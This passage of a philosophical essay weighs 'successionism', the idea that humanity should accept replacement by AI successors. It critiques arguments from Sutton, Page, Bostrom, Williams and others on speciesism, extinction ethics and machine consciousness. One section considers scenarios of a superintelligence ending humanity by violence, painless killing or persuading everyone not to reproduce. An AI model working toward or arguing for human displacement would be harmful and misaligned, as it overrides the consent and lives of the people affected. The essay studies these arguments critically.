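4. So people should accept such successors.

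The first premise conflates the gradual change of early *Homo* into humans with the displacement of a separate lineage such as the Neanderthals. It sounds safe because hardly anyone wishes that humans had never evolved. Sutton confuses the two processes when he suggests to Patel that Neanderthals gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. He is thinking of descent, but his example is closer to displacement, because the Neanderthals disappeared when we arrived.

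We can be glad that humans exist without approving of what happened to the Neanderthals. Many people exist because a war brought their grandparents together, and they don't have to think the war was good. We are also judging a result that favored us. If the Neanderthals had survived and we had not, they might have been just as pleased with that result.

The second premise depends on why it was good that humans evolved. Possible reasons include music, science, friendship, and people's ability to care about strangers and other animals. A more intelligent successor might have none of these. And none of them is good because earlier humans died out. Mozart's operas would be just as good if Neanderthals had survived. So these reasons for welcoming new minds don't yet give us a reason to want existing ones to disappear.

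A commenter in *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* who sympathises with AI heirs imagines using advanced technology to make a forest in which bears and wolves never attack people. The commenter would happily replace many poorer forests with it, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. Shiller replies to this kind of objection that artificial beings could be far more varied than humans, who all have much the same bodies and minds. Replacing humans with them might increase variety overall, but it would still remove one kind of life that nothing else could quite replace.

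The third premise became famous through a quarrel between two technology executives. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a Business Insider report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk at Musk's 2015 birthday party of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

Philosophers use "speciesism" to mean giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Page has a point if digital beings can suffer and enjoy life as we do, since it would then be hard to justify torturing one for fun just because its brain was made of silicon. But giving their interests equal weight would not require us to let them replace us. Similarly, someone who opposes racism has no duty to hand over her country to a people who would be happier there. She can welcome newcomers and respect their rights while still expecting to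 stay. Bernard Williams went further and defended loyalty to humanity as such, but people can refuse to be replaced without relying on that.

Successionists' own position may conflict with human equality. If greater intelligence or happiness gave one kind of being a claim to replace another, it is unclear why it would not also give some humans a claim to replace others. Nearly everyone rejects such claims between humans. A successionist would have to explain why they become acceptable when the difference is large enough, or when the successor is a machine.

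Even if all three premises were true, someone would still have to decide on behalf of everyone else. The people who would be displaced have not consented, and most have never been asked. Sutton wants change to be voluntary. But he predicts that succession will happen because nobody can organise the world to prevent it, in which case it will also happen to people who object.

A person may choose to have no children or to merge with a machine, but she has no right to make that choice for others. A successionist could reply that no one asked the world's permission before the Industrial Revolution, and that people do not ask their neighbours before having a baby. But a baby doesn't take away the neighbours' future. The Industrial Revolution ruined the livelihoods of many weavers who had no say in it, and the benefits to later generations did not make that fair.

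### Whose value, and whose comfort?

Samuel objects to the cosmic point of view itself. When successionists say we should make way for a more valuable species, she asks, "more valuable to whom?" She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. She does not want to freeze humanity as it is. She points out that people have always changed themselves, and that farming even altered the shape of our jaws. But she thinks we should judge which changes are worth making by their value to us, not from the point of view of the universe.

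Samuel's point is a strong reply to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, since as far as anyone knows the universe has no preferences. It is less effective against Shiller, because if artificial beings could be happy, their lives would be valuable to them, and they would be "someone" just as we are. Samuel's point doesn't rule out caring about them, but it means that people need not treat their own interests as worthless from some higher standpoint.

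In 2025, Jan Kulveit asked why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, yet they also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad that machines may outdo them at work they love. Successionism relieves both kinds of distress by presenting the end of human importance as progress and the people who bring it about as heroes. Kulveit thinks ideas that relieve widespread distress tend to spread, and he advises people to be suspicious of any that make them feel heroic.

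His account may explain some of the idea's recent popularity, but not its origin. Butler wrote about mechanical successors in 1863, and Moravec published his book when few people were anxious about building superintelligence. Some successionists may never have felt the distress. They might have gone into AI work because they were already enthusiastic about machine minds, so even if the view is common among developers, that would not show that it comforts them.

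Successionism could be true even if people believe it because it comforts them. A patient may believe she will recover because she cannot bear to think otherwise, and still be right. People who fear AI may have unflattering motives too, such as enjoying the feeling that they understand a great danger others have missed. Such motives can be a reason to give less weight to how many people hold a view, because their agreement is poor evidence if they would hold the view whether or not it was true. We then have to judge the view by its arguments.

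## Good or bad for whom?

People often call succession good or bad without saying for whom. *Homo erectus* is a useful test case because we know what came after it. Was the rise of *Homo sapiens* good or bad for *Homo erectus*?

Human evolution was mostly neither good nor bad for the individuals alive at any one time. The African population that gave rise to us changed so slowly that every mother had children much like herself. Natural selection did work partly through early deaths, but life was dangerous for every ancient population, including those that hardly changed. The individuals alive then didn't benefit either, since a toolmaker who died of an infected wound a million years ago gained nothing from the later invention of antibiotics. In Java, *Homo erectus* apparently died out before modern humans arrived, so we did not harm them.

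Whether the outcome was good for the species depends on whether we count its descendants. Nothing we would call *Homo erectus* is alive today, but we probably descend from it or a close relative. A species has no feelings, so it can't be better or worse off in the way a person can. When people say something was bad for a species, they may mean that its members suffered or that a distinctive kind of life disappeared. Our ancestors' kind of life did disappear, however well their descendants have done.

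Whether human evolution made the world better is a separate question. Humans have added music, medicine and sending food to strangers after earthquakes. They have also helped to wipe out most of the largest land mammals, and they now kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. Someone who thinks the good outweighs the harm can consistently say that our evolution improved the world, even though it did nothing for any individual *Homo erectus* and ended that species' way of life.

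### Dying out without dying early

Imagine an isolated population of 100,000 whose births fall 2 per cent short of replacement in each generation. For every 100 couples, 196 children grow up instead of 200, which nobody would notice without a census. After n generations, the size of the population is

100,000 × 0.98ⁿ

The imaginary population halves about every 34 generations and falls below one after about 570. At 25 years per generation, that takes about 14,000 years, and nobody has to die early. A real population would disappear sooner, because very small groups suffer from inbreeding and bad luck. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000. The imaginary population would fall to 40,000 after about 45 generations and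 to 150 after about 320.

Suppose instead that a more intelligent people lands on the coast and kills all 100,000 in a week. The population goes extinct in both cases, but this time every member loses the rest of their life.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The massacre is then terrible, but the slow decline is not bad at all, because each generation lives out its life and children who are never born cannot be harmed.

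Other philosophers believe in impersonal value, the goodness of a state of the world regardless of who is in it. They can see the slow decline as a loss too. About 5 million people live during those 570 generations, whereas a steady population of 100,000 would have produced 57 million. If the other 52 million would have had good lives, then on this view the world is worse without them, even though nobody has been deprived of anything.

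Counting the successors complicates the sum. Suppose newcomers gradually settle the empty land, keep the total at 100,000, and live as well as the old population did. Anyone who simply adds up well-being will find no loss. By the same method, the massacre can even be the better choice. If the victims would have lived another 30 years on average, killing them destroys 3 million years of life. But if the invaders' lives are only 1 per cent better, this adds the equivalent of 14 million years of life over 14,000 years.

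Few people would accept that conclusion, which suggests that a better total alone cannot cancel the claims of those who already exist. But a strict person-affecting view works poorly for choices that change who is born, such as the climate policies in Shiller's argument. Most people seem to rely on both ideas, and it is hard to say how much weight each should get.

### Extinction by superintelligence

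Torres distinguishes between going extinct, which happens to people, and being extinct, which is the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. They disagree about whether the state afterwards also matters.

Equivalence views hold that human extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. On these views, extinction by catastrophe is the worst possible catastrophe only because it has the highest possible death toll. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications.

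Further-loss views count the absence of humans as an additional evil. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that killing the last 1 per cent of humanity would make a much greater difference than killing the first 99, because it would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have come later. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years at the population of his day, with each person living for 100 years. On other further-loss views, the losses include unfinished science, or art that nobody would be left to enjoy.

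Pro-extinctionists believe that a world without humans would be better, usually because of human suffering or the damage people do to other species. Most of them still condemn killing. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if it results from people deciding not to have children.

Torres considers several ways a superintelligence might end humanity. It might attack people with weapons, kill everyone instantly and painlessly, or persuade everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years.

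| View | Violent attack | Instant, painless death | Everyone chooses to have no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Extremely bad | Bad, if death harms the person who dies | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Extremely bad, and worse because of the lost future | Very bad because of the lost future, whatever death does to the dead | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | A terrible way to reach a better state | Most would condemn it for cutting lives short | Good |

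The condition in the middle column comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus. He argued that death is nothing to the person who dies, because she is no longer there to suffer from it.

In the voluntary case, Torres assumes that the superintelligence uses good arguments. But a machine that could persuade the whole world to stop having children could probably persuade people of falsehoods too, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they had chosen freely. The last generation would also suffer, because seventy years after the final birth there would be nobody under 70 to run the hospitals. Benatar himself thinks this suffering might justify having some more children, so that humanity could end in stages. In the 14,000-year decline, the problem would hardly arise until near the end, because young people would make up roughly their usual share of the population.

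Torres adds that knowing about the extinction would cause distress that other disasters do not. In hard times people comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but in this case that would be false. Even someone who cares only about how extinction happens can therefore see more harm in it than the deaths alone.

People who agree that human extinction would be bad may still mean different things by "human". Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Torres points out that by this definition, a superintelligence that killed all of us would itself count as humanity, so humanity would not have gone extinct. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill likewise count descendants of comparable moral status as human, even if they aren't biological.

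On an equivalence view, successors would do little to change how bad our extinction is, since the deaths would be just as bad whoever came next. On a further-loss view, successors could make it far less bad. If it matters most that trillions of future beings live well, those beings could perhaps be machines. Someone who starts out deeply concerned about human extinction can therefore end up willing to see *Homo sapiens* replaced.

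### Is siding with humans like racism?

Many people would reject that exchange because they care about human beings in particular. Successionists call this a bias in favour of one's own species. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) defends this loyalty without claiming that humans are important to the universe. Like Samuel, he rejects the universe's point of view. Humans matter to us, and he sees nothing surprising or shameful in that.

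Critics of species bias prefer to base moral claims on abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness. Williams asks why those abilities should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because a world with self-aware beings is simply better, he suspects the critics are again relying on the universe's point of view.

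He also finds a difference in structure between this loyalty and racism. Racists who are asked to justify themselves seldom stop at "he's black". They make false claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, people who hear that humans are in a burning building send help without needing any further theory about what humans are like. Williams admits that this attitude could still be a prejudice, but exposing a false belief would not work against it, as it often does against racism.

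Williams also considers Robert Nozick's argument that if we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than we are, then visitors as far above us as we are above animals could claim the right to eat us. Williams answers that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, rather than how far it falls below us. People would understand as much as they do now even if a superintelligence arrived, so on this reasoning they would keep their moral standing.

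In Williams's final example, benevolent and fair-minded aliens with long experience of running peaceful societies offer to run ours, and to remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities painlessly. He then supposes that they know our history well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

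In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) quotes a reply by the philosopher Peter Singer, a leading critic of species bias. Singer says he is on the side that does what is right. He considers it far-fetched that a fair judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should resist the instinct to defend our species, as we should resist tribal instincts.

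The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon, and expects that we would hardly mind. Grau, who defends Williams, agrees, but says this is because the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense, which existed long before anyone knew about genes.

This is a fair reply, but it makes Williams's view less useful against successors. If silicon neighbours can count as human, perhaps uploaded people or machines that had grown up among us could too. Loyalty to humanity does not settle who counts as human. Williams notes that the gap between us and other apes is so wide because the other human species have disappeared. If a village of *Homo erectus* had survived, we would have to decide whether they were on our side.

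Loyalty to our own species also gives machines no reason to spare us, since if humans may favour humans, machines may presumably favour machines. Singer's impartial principles offer us more protection, because a superintelligence that accepted them would have to count our suffering equally. But the same principles could also require us to make way for machines. In practice, a machine that argued for this would usually benefit from our absence, so it should not be the one to decide.

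### What successors would need

Some philosophers would welcome artificial successors only as a last resort. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) think humanity is worth preserving, and propose successors as insurance in case climate change or an incurable virus makes extinction unavoidable. They argue that if Earth is the only place with beings who can feel, our disappearance might be a loss for the whole universe.

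Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. Real robots might learn a person's memories, habits and affections, while their designers tried to leave out antisocial tendencies. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that such robots would probably not be conscious as we are, and so would preserve only part of what is valuable about human life. But the robots might still treat one another well. They might even restart life from simple chemicals and guide its evolution until it again produced beings who could feel.

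In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler (2024) doubts that robots without conscious experience would preserve much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything we did. As sleepwalkers, we might become superb pianists or finish a great novel, but nobody would consciously hear the music or read the book. He also imagines a world of programs like AlphaZero, each making new advances in its own field, with no conscious observer.

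These examples are convincing about the robots' own lives. They do not refute the hope that the robots might bring back conscious beings, but in that case most of the value would come from those later beings, and the robots would be useful as a means of bringing them back.

Erler also wonders whether the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction, though he grants that some insurance may be wise. That insurance would be least useful against a hostile superintelligence because, as Erler points out, an AI strong enough to protect our successors from it could probably have protected us.

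It may be very hard to tell whether successors are conscious. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner devised a test that involves asking a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and leaving its body, which should make most sense to something that has experiences. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass unless developers restricted their training. A model that has learned from human writing can repeat what people say about these ideas. If we thought there was only an even chance that our successors felt anything, their lives would have to be twice as good as ours just to match ours in expected well-being, before we counted any harm to the people they replaced.

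Consciousness is also not enough, because a conscious being's life can go well or badly. Conscious machines that lived in fear or frustration would make the world worse, and copying could produce enormous numbers of them.

Even happy successors might disappoint us. They could be machines that take intense pleasure in counting grains of sand and care about nothing else. Someone concerned only with total well-being should be satisfied with them, but anyone who hoped that friendship, curiosity or justice would continue would find little to be glad about. On a person-affecting view, the machines' happiness would matter once they existed, but never existing would not have been bad for them.

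Successors could care about things we recognise without sharing our tastes. A skull from Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.8 million years old, belonged to an early member of our genus who lived for years after losing all but one tooth. Companions may have helped by finding or preparing soft food, though the skull doesn't prove this. If they did, we can understand why, even though we know almost nothing else about what they cared about.

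### Becoming the successor yourself

Erler contrasts the usual "malignant" extinction with a "benign" one, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears but its members live on as something else. No individual *Homo erectus* could have experienced this, since each died long before the change was noticeable. Technology might make a comparable change possible within a single lifetime, so the person who changed could also enjoy the result.

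Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He defines a posthuman as a being that greatly exceeds what any present human can reach without new technology in at least one of three capacities: staying healthy, thinking, and enjoying life and responding well to others.

Bostrom asks readers to imagine going through the change themselves. Your bad knee heals and your mind becomes clearer. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a novel. By your 170th birthday, you are listening to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music, and every day is a joy. Bostrom means that such a life would be good for the person living it, whatever it did for anyone else.

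In *Humanity's End*, Nicholas Agar (2010) opposes changes this radical. He thinks the value of experiences is relative to a species, so humans have a strong reason to remain human. According to Bronstein's (2010) review of the book, Agar finds no evidence that posthumans would share our values or relationships, or even still enjoy chess, as Bostrom expects.

Bronstein supports him by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Few people take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair or eating ants off a stick, as chimpanzees do. But people do enjoy having someone brush their hair, and both species like sweet fruit, play and the company of their young. This suggests that posthumans would lose some of our pleasures and keep others.

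If value is relative to a species, it is also hard to call the change bad overall. An early member of our genus might have refused a life of office work and opera, just as we would refuse a life of scavenging. Each preference is reasonable for the one who has it, but neither shows which life is better. Agar's point is most convincing as a warning that a life with greater abilities may not be better for us as we are now.

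Bostrom and Agar disagree less than their titles suggest. Bostrom claims only that some kinds of posthuman life would be good for us, and he sets aside risks, costs and effects on society, which are among Agar's main concerns. Agar fears, for instance, that people who expected to live for centuries would have so many more years to lose that they might use unaltered humans in medical experiments. Bronstein adds that people too poor to get malaria treatment would have no access to enhancement.

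Other people could lose out even in Bostrom's cheerful story. As your mind improves, you stop spending weekends with your old friends from the pub and find new ones who share your more serious interests. This may be good for you, but your old friends lose your company.

Agar also responds to people who compare opposition to posthumans with racism. He says racism harms people who exist, whereas a preference for not creating posthumans is "mere existential prejudice" against beings who are only theoretical. This person-affecting argument applies only until somebody creates a posthuman. After that, treating the posthuman badly would be ordinary prejudice.

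It is also unclear whether the one who enjoys the new life would still be you. Bostrom treats this as one of three reasons for doubting that becoming posthuman could be good for us. The other two are our ways of life and our commitments to particular people or projects.

Many philosophers think a person survives through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and desires. If you keep 80 per cent of these from each decade to the next, you will change little in any one decade, but by 170 you will have only about 3.5 per cent of what you had at 20. If an unbroken chain is enough, you have survived and the good life is yours. If what matters is how much of the original is left, the 170-year-old is more like a descendant. Ordinary ageing raises a milder form of the same problem, since a woman of 80 may have little in common with the girl she was at six. Most of us still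 say she is the same person, and few children object to growing up.

Uploading is riskier. Agar warns that the most dramatic ways of raising our intelligence could kill us. If a machine destroys your brain while scanning it and then starts a computer copy, the copy will remember your whole life. But the machine could just as easily start two copies, and they could not both be you, since they would be two separate people. Asking a copy would not settle whether you had survived, because it would remember being you either way.
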